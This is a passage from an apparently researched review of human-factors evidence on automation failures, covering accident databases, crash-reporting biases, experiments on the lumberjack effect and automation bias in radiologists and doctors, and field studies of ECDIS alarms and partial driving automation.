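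Most of the cases came from books and papers about design failures, whose writers had chosen them to make a point, so the collection is not a statistical sample. Shortening the accounts again lost some detail. In the summary of the Royal Majesty grounding, for example, the GPS receiver switches modes "without warning", but the actual receiver chirped for a second and changed its display.

One of the two then used his own judgement to classify each failure under design, procedure, management or training, or several of these. Such judgements are hard to keep consistent. He put the Everglades crash in two categories but an A300 that stalled off Florida in the 1990s in only one, although in both cases the automation had stopped controlling something and the crew had not noticed.

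The table has 74 marks, and 29 of the 38 failures have more than one. This is reasonable evidence that such failures often have several kinds of cause, and that all four kinds occur. The table can't show which kind is most common in automation accidents, partly because some of the cases had little or nothing to do with automation. Sheridan and Nadler say this about the Concorde crash, which began with a metal strip on the runway. They also included a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open, a badly laid-out ballot paper and a contaminated polio vaccine. These cases distort the totals. Of the five failures with three marks each, three are the vaccine, a steel oxygen bottle carried into an MRI room, and nurses losing count of surgical sponges.

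### Where the 77 per cent came from

Some published percentages are less reliable than this table, although they look more so. Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*, write that 77 per cent of the incidents in NASA's reporting system are related to over-reliance on automation. If that were right, over-reliance would be by far the biggest problem in aviation.

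The number comes from a 1994 analysis by the psychologists Mosier, Skitka and Korte, which found a probable failure to monitor in 77 per cent of incidents already suspected of involving over-reliance. That is a percentage of the suspected cases, not of the whole database. If 100 out of 10,000 reports had raised the suspicion, 77 would include a probable failure to monitor, which is less than 1 per cent of the total.

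Papadimitriou and colleagues also give a far lower figure from the same reporting system. Jones and Endsley classified the situation awareness errors in 143 reports from 1986 to 1992 and attributed 2.77 per cent of those errors to over-reliance on automation. According to Gawron, the most common type of error was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task.

The two figures are compatible because one describes the form that suspected over-reliance took, and the other is how often two researchers gave over-reliance as the reason for an error. Neither is a share of flights, though the lower figure is closer to a measure of how common over-reliance was. It depends on how the researchers classified cases that fit more than one category. Gawron cites the Everglades crash as an example of task distraction, for instance, while the NTSB also raised over-reliance. A crew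 that spends four minutes on a light bulb because it expects the autopilot to hold the altitude is both distracted and over-reliant.

Shares of causes can also mislead, because a cause's share can rise even as it leads to fewer accidents. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that human causes account for 80 per cent of aviation accidents, and that the share has grown as automation has spread. That growth does not by itself show that pilots have become worse. If accidents from mechanical faults fell from 60 a year to 10, and those from human error fell from 40 to 30, the human share would rise from 40 to 75 per cent.

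### Counting crashes of automated cars

Since 2021, NHTSA has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. According to the NTSB, a crash involving partial driving automation must be reported if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Separate rules cover cars that drive themselves.

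A company named in NHTSA's order has to report a crash only after receiving notice of it. Most cars with partial automation belong to private owners, and NHTSA acknowledges that the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it.

How a carmaker learns of crashes greatly affects how many it reports. By December 2025 Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports of crashes involving partial automation, about 85 per cent of the total. Ford had submitted 35, and nine other carmakers had submitted fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars transmit data to the company, which learned of 83 per cent of its reported crashes that way. Ford's cars did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Remote data was the listed source for only two of Ford's reports, while at least 16 came from drivers or their representatives.

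Tesla's system may also crash more often, or its owners may use it more. But a study of nine other large carmakers found that 54 per cent of their 2023 models could steer themselves within a lane, so many other cars might have had reportable crashes. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many of them. A company that collects less data from its cars looks safer. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* proposes that any maker able to receive such data be required to check it for crashes.

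A single driverless car crash can produce several reports, because the manufacturer, the software developer and the operator may each file one. This is one reason NHTSA warns that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric". The agency also lacks data on how many of these vehicles there are and how many miles they travel, which it says the manufacturers hold. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to collect the mileage data, but gave up on that recommendation in 2026 and recorded the response as unacceptable. Also in 2026, IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, asked for standard reporting of miles.

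### Counting injuries from medical devices

The FDA's public database of device reports, MAUDE, has similar gaps. It contains reports of deaths and serious injuries that manufacturers and hospitals have to submit, reports of malfunctions that could cause such harm, and voluntary reports from doctors and patients. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year and does not verify each one. Several people can report the same event, and a manufacturer can sometimes combine many similar malfunctions in one summary.

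The agency therefore warns against using the reports to calculate how often a device fails or to compare devices. A sudden rise in reports is still a useful signal, as with the TruDi sinus navigation system, but a recall or a news story can also cause one.

### Why a count cannot rank two systems

Report counts alone cannot show whether Tesla's or Ford's partial automation crashes more often. Tesla's 2,439 reports are about 70 times Ford's 35, but the two would have the same rate of reported crashes if drivers covered about 70 times as many miles with Tesla's system. The table shows how the comparison changes with the ratio of miles and the share of Ford's crashes that Ford hears about, neither of which the public knows. It assumes that Tesla hears about all of its own crashes.

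| Miles with Tesla's system for each mile with Ford's | If Ford hears of every crash | If Ford hears of one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Tesla's rate is 39% higher | Tesla's rate is 72% lower |
| 100 | Tesla's rate is 30% lower | Tesla's rate is 86% lower |

The same counts can make either company look safer. Even a correct crash rate would need careful interpretation, because Ford's hands-free mode works only on approved highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than towns. Injury totals for Tandem's and Insulet's insulin pumps also can't show which is safer until they are divided by the number of users and the time they wore the pump.

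The unit of exposure can also distort comparisons of risk. Papadimitriou and colleagues put the risk of death on Europe's roads at more than 20 times that of other transport, comparing 5.8 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres with 0.05 to 0.35 per billion passenger-kilometres. A car with two people in it travels one vehicle-kilometre for every two passenger-kilometres, so the comparison overstates the relative risk of road travel. Roads are still far more dangerous under any reasonable assumption about how many people each car carries.

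### Accidents avoided

Accident reports do not include the accidents that automation prevented. To estimate how many there were, researchers have to compare accident rates with and without automation.

Driverless taxis are relatively easy to study because one company runs the fleet and knows how many miles it drives. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Serious crashes are rare, so the first figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 39 to 99 per cent. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re had earlier studied liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, they found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage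 and 92 per cent fewer for injuries.

I think Waymo's cars very likely crash less than human drivers on the roads where they operate. Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, and the human figures need a correction for crashes that nobody reports to the police, but the reductions are large and two different kinds of data agree. The 2025 study covers 56.7 million miles, which is too few to settle the question of deaths. American drivers have about 1.2 fatal injuries per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have fewer than one over that distance. A low crash rate also would not have exposed the fault that led Waymo's cars past stopped school buses in Austin, because none of those incidents involved a collision.

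The best recent evidence on automatic emergency braking comes from a partnership in which NHTSA and carmakers pool their data. Its 2025 study covered about 98 million vehicles and found that the technology cut the rate at which cars ran into the back of others by 49 per cent. The reduction was 46 per cent in models from 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023. The technology reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only about 9 per cent.

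The researchers used the number of times a car was hit from behind as a stand-in for how far it had travelled, because that number depends on how much people drive the car and hardly at all on whether it can brake by itself. Relative to how often they were hit from behind, cars with the system hit others about 49% less often than cars without it. This estimate is an average over many ordinary crashes, so it does not conflict with the failure of Ford's system to brake for stopped cars at highway speed. The 2029 federal requirement is meant to cover such cases, but NHTSA announced a move to delay it in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

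The evidence for automatic train protection is more indirect. In the United States, Congress required a version called positive train control after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in 2008, and railways had it working on the required lines by the end of 2020. The NTSB counted 154 accidents over about half a century, with more than 300 deaths, that positive train control could have prevented. This count relies on investigators' judgements and leaves out any accidents the equipment might cause. With only about three such accidents a year, it takes several years to tell a real fall from chance. The equipment also records each time it stops a train, but counting these stops would overstate the number of accidents avoided, because in many cases the driver would have braked a moment later.

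## Experiments: what people do when automation fails or gives wrong advice

In an experiment, researchers can put many people through the same automation failure, change one thing about the automation, and count both those who cope and those who don't. Accident reports and crash rates contain little information about how most people respond to such failures.

### How a failure experiment works

Most of these experiments follow the same plan. Participants perform a simulated task, such as keeping the air in a spacecraft cabin safe to breathe. Some do it by hand, some have a system that diagnoses faults, and others have one that also repairs them. The automation works reliably long enough for participants to trust it, then stops or makes a mistake without warning. The researchers compare performance before and after the failure at each degree of automation, and often measure workload and situation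 awareness too.

To rank the systems, researchers usually divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, an alarm for an abnormal heartbeat works at the first stage, a program that suggests a diagnosis at the second, software that recommends a drug at the third and a pump that delivers the drug at the fourth. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at one stage or extends to a later one.

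Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), illustrate the lumberjack effect with a system that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate when it works, but they should do worse with it than with a less automated version when it is wrong.

### The case for the lumberjack effect

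Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues tested this prediction in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments. For each one, they calculated how closely the results followed the degree of automation. On their scale, +1 means a measure rose consistently as automation increased, −1 means it fell consistently, and 0 means there was no pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
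|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the results of individual experiments were mixed. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell as automation increased, four found no change and two found that it rose. The averages also can't show how much worse people did after a failure, because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. The researchers therefore counted only whether each difference was statistically significant, so a small experiment that just missed significance counted as showing no effect.

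The losses seemed largest where the automation began to choose actions instead of only analysing information. A plausible reason is that people who still have to decide what to do must keep thinking about the situation. Among experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of them tested anyone after a failure, which is too few to support a rule for designers.

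A more serious limitation is that 14 of the 18 experiments used students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the other four, which used airline pilots, air traffic controllers and two groups of military personnel. None of the four showed that more automation made people worse at handling a failure or less aware of the situation. Only the experiment with pilots showed a benefit in routine work.

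However, these four experiments are weak evidence against the lumberjack effect. Two of them did not test performance after a failure, and one of the military studies had only six participants. The 2014 scoring counted the controllers' result as no difference in routine work, but Balfe, Sharples and Wilson write in *Impact of Automation* that the controllers performed better with automation as long as it made no mistakes.

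### Stuck valves in a nuclear control room

Greg Jamieson, an engineer in Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, reanalysed data from a more realistic test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). In the 2002 test, eight crews of licensed nuclear operators worked in the institute's full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant.

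Nuclear operators follow detailed written procedures. In the experiment, each crew carried these out with a computer's help at three degrees of automation and, for comparison, manually.

Each run began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 small valves that control the larger relief valves, and one relief valve stuck open. The computer could not move to the next step of the procedure while the valve was stuck. Later a disturbance, such as a leak, triggered the relief system, and then the reactor shut down automatically and did so again. Each time, the crew was supposed to stop the loss of coolant by closing another valve in the same line. At Three Mile Island, someone also closed such a valve, but more than two hours late.

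The crews' response times, task performance and workload did not differ reliably with the degree of automation, and their situation awareness rose as automation increased. If the lumberjack effect had applied here, they should have handled the stuck valve worst when they had the most automation.

The operators' own impressions were less favourable. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 presentation of the same data, reports that operators' ratings showed they cooperated less easily with the more automated versions and had more trouble staying in the loop.

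The presentation also covers three related simulator studies:

- In France in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after a failure. Most of the participants were engineers, and they worked alone instead of in crews.
- In 2009, automation ran a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators might have lost track, and found 17 candidates. After process experts had examined these, they concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.
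- In 1998, experts had ranked six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the ranking by calculating it from the number and length of automatic actions, and found that they could get almost any order by changing the formula.

The last study raises a problem for the whole theory, because a real plant may not have a single "degree of automation" to raise or lower. Researchers can add one automatic function at a time to a laboratory task, but a plant has hundreds of control loops, interlocks and shutdown systems.

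### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues welcomed the use of professional crews but made five objections to the study. The most important was that the valve had failed, not the automation. In their view, a proper test would have taken the computer away or made it give a wrong instruction. A working computer might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more automation might then help more.

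This objection is only partly right, because the nuclear study is a reasonable test of one common kind of failure. The computer was not broken, but it could not continue, so the crews lost some of its help when they needed it. Many automation accidents happen this way. Uber's car at Tempe and the load-shedding system in the Iberian blackout also worked as designed in situations they could not handle. The study did not test wrong advice, which a crew may be more likely to follow when the computer does more of the work.

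Their objection to the awareness measure is stronger. After each run, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. By the end of a run, the crew may also have worked out what had confused them earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning chose this method partly to avoid interrupting the crews, a real difficulty in a realistic simulator, but the finding that awareness rose is the weakest part of their case. Tao (2021) tested automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found good performance and lower workload at a high degree of automation, but reduced awareness.

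The third objection was that the study had not measured routine performance, so it could not show the benefit that is supposed to accompany the drawback. This is true, but it does not explain why the drawback did not appear.

The fourth concerned the number of crews, since with only eight a real difference could easily go undetected. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), which added data from two more scenarios and kept their sceptical conclusion. The degree of automation still made no reliable difference to response time or performance, so a large effect in this simulator looks unlikely. However, every run included a stuck valve, so after the first run the crews had reason to expect one. Jamieson and Skraaning later replied that the remedy had remained far from obvious, and that crews varied widely in whether and when they found it. That suggests the task stayed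 difficult, but the crews may still have expected the fault.

Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' complaints about the more automated versions deserved more weight. The complaints are a useful warning to designers, but they may be partly due to the system being unfamiliar, and the operators did not perform worse with those versions.

The experiments support the lumberjack effect fairly well for novices doing simple tasks. Experiments with professionals running complex plants are too few and too inconsistent to predict what an extra step of automation will do. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open. Their position is easier to defend than Jamieson and Skraaning's claim that the theory has little to offer designers of complex systems, because that claim is based on only eight crews.

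### What counts as a failure?

The dispute over the valve led to a wider debate. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers had never properly defined the term. If it covers only a breakdown of the automation itself, it leaves out many real accidents. If it covers every misunderstanding about automation, it explains very little. They proposed three categories of failure:

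- Elementary failures, in which one part of the automation stops working, as when FirstEnergy's alarm software went silent in 2003.
- Systemic failures, in which parts combine badly or the automation acts on false information. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver and autopilot are an example.
- Breakdowns between people and automation, for instance because a mode is hidden.

They put mistakes by people and organisations in a separate group.

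Fifteen commentaries followed. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) took the operator's point of view and counted any loss of the automation's help as a failure, whatever caused it. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019. A faulty sensor signalled that the plane's nose was too high, and an automatic system responded by pushing the nose down. Boeing had expected pilots to deal with such a fault by following a standard checklist, but the same sensor also set off alarms and false readings, and the pilots were busy trying to make sense of them. Someone who could see only the sensor's signal might have guessed that the sensor was faulty, because it indicated a stall throughout an otherwise normal climb.

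Laboratory experiments rarely reproduce this kind of failure. Typically the automation stops or makes errors at random, so participants cannot learn when to distrust it, as train operators and pilots with years of experience often have. Experiments may therefore overstate how badly professionals cope with weaknesses they already know about, and understate how badly they cope with a fault that also sets off many false alarms.

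Other commentators objected to the separate group for human mistakes. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that such mistakes may come from the design of the automation or from poor training. In the Everglades crash, for example, someone probably nudged the control wheel, which sounds like a human slip, but the display made the effect easy to miss. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, worried about how people would use the labels after an accident. "Automation failure" directs attention to the technology and "human performance" to the operator, but neither directs it to an organisation that knew about a problem and did not fix it.

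Much of the disagreement about how to classify failures is about words, and the right categories depend on their purpose. They matter to experimenters because people may respond differently to different failures. Cooke describes an experiment that suggests they do. Teams of three took reconnaissance photographs with a simulated drone. One member of each team was supposedly an artificial intelligence but was really a person working for the researchers. When a display failed, the other two worked around the problem by passing each other the missing information. When the supposed AI misunderstood them, they kept repeating the request, and often gave up and missed the photograph. Some thought the mistake must be their own, because they expected the AI to know the task better than they did.

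The two failures differed in more than their labels, because a blank display is easier to recognise than a teammate's misunderstanding. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that results about one kind of failure hold for another. Skraaning and Jamieson were right about this. Their critics were also right that nobody can infer from the stuck valve how the same crews would have handled wrong advice.

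### On the road: looking at the danger and still hitting it

Victor and colleagues (2018) tested drivers on a track, in a car that automatically steered and followed the vehicle ahead. After about half an hour of faultless automated driving, the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed an obstacle, either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The automation did not react to it. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the obstacle.

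The drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle. The researchers had told all the drivers that the system had limits and that they were responsible for supervising it, and reminders during the drive had kept their eyes on the road. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute the crashes mainly to the drivers' high trust in the car. The drivers who crashed apparently saw the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it.

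This result complicates the case for better driver monitoring. Unlike the driver in San Antonio, the drivers who crashed on the test track were already looking where they should, so even a stricter camera that measures only gaze would not have warned them. Keeping drivers involved in the steering, as the NTSB prefers, might help more, although Victor and colleagues found that keeping hands on the wheel was not enough.

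The 28 per cent comes from an experiment in which every driver met an obstacle that the car would ignore, so it does not show how often drivers fail on real roads. Some people might also have hit the obstacle while driving by hand. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a review of experiments on partial driving automation, describes earlier findings about its effects on drivers in normal use as mixed. For example, some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on, but others did not.

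### At sea: trust did not predict who noticed

Pazouki and colleagues (2018) tested trainee deck officers in a ship simulator whose autopilot failed. According to a summary by Papadimitriou and colleagues, the trainees' trust in automation had no relation to how quickly they recognised the failure, and the quickest trainee was the one with the most trust. If over-reliance delays people's response, those who trust a machine most should be the slowest to notice that it has failed.

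Driving studies have given less consistent results. In a simulator study with 69 participants, those with more trust in a fully automated car took longer to regain control in an emergency. In another study, trust did not predict how often drivers looked towards places where a hazard might be hidden. One explanation is that trust affects how often people check, while noticing a particular fault also depends on skill, the display and luck. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor way to decide who can safely monitor an automated system.

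The experiment with trainees also does not show whether the officers of the Royal Majesty would have kept a better watch without an autopilot, because all the trainees had one. It examined how trust related to performance, and researchers would need a group that steered by hand to answer the question.

### Rail signalling: a closed platform

Balfe and colleagues tested experts with automation that British railways already used, which brought their experiment closer to everyday work. Six signallers from a large London signal box worked on a training simulator that reproduced their own area and timetable. A signaller sets the route for each train and decides which goes first at a junction. The researchers compared three ways of doing this, each for 30 minutes, and closed a platform at a busy station halfway through. The simulator scored each run by how well the trains kept to the timetable,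 and the signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale.

| Who set the routes | Timetable score | Workload before the closure | Workload after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signaller | 75% | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Fixed automatic routes, with the signaller handling exceptions | 82% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| A computer that used the timetable and resolved conflicts | 85% | 1.8 | 3.7 |

With more automation, trains kept better time and signallers had less work, even after the platform closed. Scores varied least with the computer, although two of the six signallers did better with the simpler automatic routes. Those routes provided most of the benefit, and the difference between the two automated versions was not statistically significant.

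Workload rose most steeply with the computer, because signallers who had been passive suddenly had to take part. They also used a safety device, an electronic reminder placed on a signal to block a route, partly to stop the computer from sending trains the wrong way. These signallers knew their system's weaknesses and had a simple way to restrain it, which few drivers have.

The study is good evidence that automation can help experts in both normal and disrupted conditions, but it is a weak test of the lumberjack effect. As in the nuclear study, the disturbance was in the system that people controlled, and the automation kept working. The simulator gave only one score for the whole run, so the researchers could not tell whether performance had fallen after the closure. They also did not measure situation awareness, because they knew of no validated way to do so in signalling.

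### Doctors and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. Each X-ray came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

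| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. This is strong evidence of automation bias, because the researchers controlled the advice and knew the right answers. However, the figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done without any. Putting an X-ray in the wrong category is also not always as serious as missing a cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to similar care.

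Language models add a further difficulty because they can give a fluent explanation for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors were given six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors, and the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to the rest. The doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73 per cent for the others. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 7 to 21).

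That average includes three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, it averaged about 28 points per case. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, so such training does not fully protect people against wrong advice. It may still have helped, but only a comparison with untrained doctors could show that. The trial was also small, and the doctors worked from written cases, so they could not question a patient, whose answers might have exposed the mistake.

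### Why AI can mislead radiologists and still find more cancer

The largest trial of AI in breast screening had a much more favourable result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for the usual pair of radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms.

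The Swedish trial is consistent with the experiments on wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the advice is wrong, while the Swedish researchers measured the overall result of right and wrong advice in ordinary screening. That result depends on how often the AI errs as well as on how much harm each error does.

Suppose, for illustration, that good advice raises a radiologist's accuracy by 10 percentage points and bad advice lowers it by 40. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, the average gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40, or 7.5 points. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, the gains and losses cancel out. At 70 per cent, the radiologist does 5 points worse than with no AI. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the suggestions after the first ten were right 70 per cent of the time. Balfe and colleagues cite research that found automation to be worse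 than none when it is right less than about 70 per cent of the time, although the true figure must depend on the task.

The Swedish radiologists also used the AI to sort the X-rays by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores, with suspicious areas marked. This directed human attention to the women most likely to have cancer. Interim results had shown that it also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from this division of work, which an experiment with one reader and one suggestion cannot reproduce.

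The trial leaves some uncertainty about how much the women benefited. A programme can detect more cancers partly by finding slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. A fall in cancers that appear between screenings is a better sign of benefit, since these were missed by screening or grew quickly. These cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial gives good evidence that AI-supported screening was no worse than the usual method on this measure, with much less work for the radiologists.

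An overall gain can also hide cases in which the AI gave a low score to a woman with cancer and the single radiologist agreed. Without AI, a second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers. A screening programme could estimate how often this happens by mixing old X-rays with known diagnoses into the daily work and giving some of them deliberately wrong scores. The radiologists would need to know that such tests take place, but not which X-rays are used.

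## Observation and surveys of automation in everyday use

Observation and surveys can show how common a habit is when nothing goes wrong, which researchers need to know to judge how dangerous it is. After a grounding, investigators may find that the crew had silenced the electronic chart's alarms, as on the Muros. That finding alone does not show that silencing the alarms helped to cause the accident. If nine in ten ships sail with these alarms off, about nine in ten of the ships that run aground will have had them off even if the alarms make no difference. Watching people for weeks also gives habits time to form, which a half-hour experiment does not.

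### Electronic charts on 31 ships

By 2018, British and Danish investigators had been finding the same misuse of ECDIS, the electronic chart system, in groundings for ten years. To find out whether crews on ordinary ships misused it too, they interviewed 155 users and observed voyages on 31 ships in European waters between February and July 2018, according to MAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study*.

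On ordinary ships, too, most operators disabled the alarms or ignored the alerts, the heads of the two agencies wrote in a statement on the Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board's page *Application and usability of ECDIS*. The silent alarms on the Muros were therefore less unusual than they seem in the accident report.

Officers nevertheless agreed that the system's live position made navigation safer, and nearly all the masters of ships without paper charts said they would not go back to paper. With the system, officers don't have to walk to the chart table to plot each position. On some ships, it can also lay the radar picture over the chart, so an officer can check whether the two coastlines match and detect the kind of GPS error that grounded the Royal Majesty.

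The alarms sounded most often in harbour approaches, where officers needed them least. The ship is always close to shallow water there, and a pilot and the bridge team are usually watching the buoys already, so another alarm only interrupts them. Some officers left the alarm limits unset, and some muted the sound. Where the software did not allow muting, some disabled the sounder itself.

Officers had a similar reason for choosing settings that accident reports call inappropriate. The safety contour, which marks the edge of safe water, has to follow a depth line already on the chart. Suppose a ship needs 11 metres of water and the chart has lines at 10 and 20. The system uses the deeper line, so it shows everything shallower than 20 metres as unsafe, including a channel 15 metres deep that the ship could safely use. If the officer enters 10 metres, the false warnings stop, but water 10 to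 11 metres deep, which is too shallow for the ship, also appears safe.

The investigators found it harder to explain why users left alarms off along open coasts, where alarms sound less often and an officer alone at night may need one. A likely reason is that many users were reluctant to change settings in case they could not restore them, so a setting chosen for the harbour could stay in place for the whole voyage. The depth alarm on the Royal Majesty had also stayed at its harbour setting.

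Practice differed from what designers and regulators had assumed in other ways:

- The system needs a user who adjusts it as the waters change. Most officers knew the everyday functions well but had little understanding of the rest, and some of those who planned routes did not know the difference between the safety contour and the safety depth.
- The automatic route check was supposed to catch dangerous plans. It produced so many minor warnings that some planners ignored it and relied on a visual check, as the second officer of the Muros had.
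- Many ships' procedures required officers to check the satellite position by plotting bearings, as on paper. This is awkward with a trackball and seldom reveals an error, so some officers thought it did more harm than good. Port inspectors did not always accept the radar overlay as a substitute.

DMAIB concluded that the choice of which warnings to automate seemed to reflect what was technically possible more than what officers needed.

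The study's evidence of over-reliance is mixed. Some masters and pilots complained that officers looked at the screen instead of out of the window. Observers found that officers seldom looked at the screen in open water, where little on it changed, and concentrated on it when it became busy. One officer thought that having the electronic chart beside the window left at least as much time for looking out as paper charts had.

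The investigators also concluded that officers' paper-chart skills were declining, which made them a weaker backup if ECDIS failed. Few officers had trained for such a failure. Masters were reluctant to disconnect the GPS for practice, so any drills tended to be discussions round a table. The investigators did not test the officers' chart work, so they did not measure any decline. Some younger officers, like the later generation Bainbridge worried about, had never navigated with paper charts at sea and so had no such skill to lose.

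Officers may have behaved better than usual with an investigator on the bridge, so the study could understate the bad habits. It also cannot show how much these habits raise the risk of grounding, because the investigators did not compare accident rates between ships with alarms on and ships with alarms off.

Newer evidence suggests that the problems have persisted. In more than 5,000 assessments of ECDIS users since early 2024, a recurring fault was safety settings that did not match the charted depths (Admiralty, 2026). Most of the 154 seafarers surveyed for *From Paper to Digital* thought ECDIS made navigation safer, but they applied its safety settings inconsistently.

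In July 2025, after a series of serious collisions, MAIB called for a rethink of watchkeeping. It wrote that "humans do not make good monitors" and are often reluctant to use functions that would alert them to danger, according to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025). The ECDIS study supports the point about reluctance but also shows that officers had some good reasons for it. Collisions alone are weaker evidence that people monitor poorly, because they leave out the watches that went well.

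### A month with partial automation

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied 29 drivers from the Boston area who used a Volvo for four weeks as if it were their own. Its partial driving automation, Pilot Assist, required them to keep their hands on the wheel. Analysts watched video of the drives and noted when drivers were using their hands for something else, such as a phone, the car's controls, food or grooming.

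Volvo changed the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows how much of their time on motorways and similar roads the drivers spent on these other activities.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
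| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted with it. This is consistent with people being careful with an unfamiliar machine and then relaxing. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

The last column is a reason for caution. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the second fortnight, so its 24.7 per cent amounts to roughly nine minutes among ten people. A single long distraction, such as a meal, could change the result. In that fortnight, group B was also the only group that was significantly more distracted overall with Pilot Assist than without it, after the researchers allowed for repeated observations of the same people.

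Particular habits changed just as unevenly. In group A, the share of Pilot Assist time spent with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent, and the share spent manipulating a phone rose from 1.3 to 6.3 per cent. Group B almost never took both hands off the wheel and did not manipulate a phone in the second fortnight, but spent much more time eating, grooming or handling objects.

Group C's drivers had the newest software, but the researchers had also recruited them for their motorway mileage and trained them differently. Groups A and B had heard mainly about the system's limits, and group C mainly about its benefits. This training may have encouraged group C to relax sooner, but the study cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences.

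Malay Mail (2024) quoted a response that accepted that Pilot Assist could reduce drivers' visual attention, but attributed this to drivers feeling safe. This explanation offers little reassurance, because a driver who feels safe may be the slowest to react when the system misses something.

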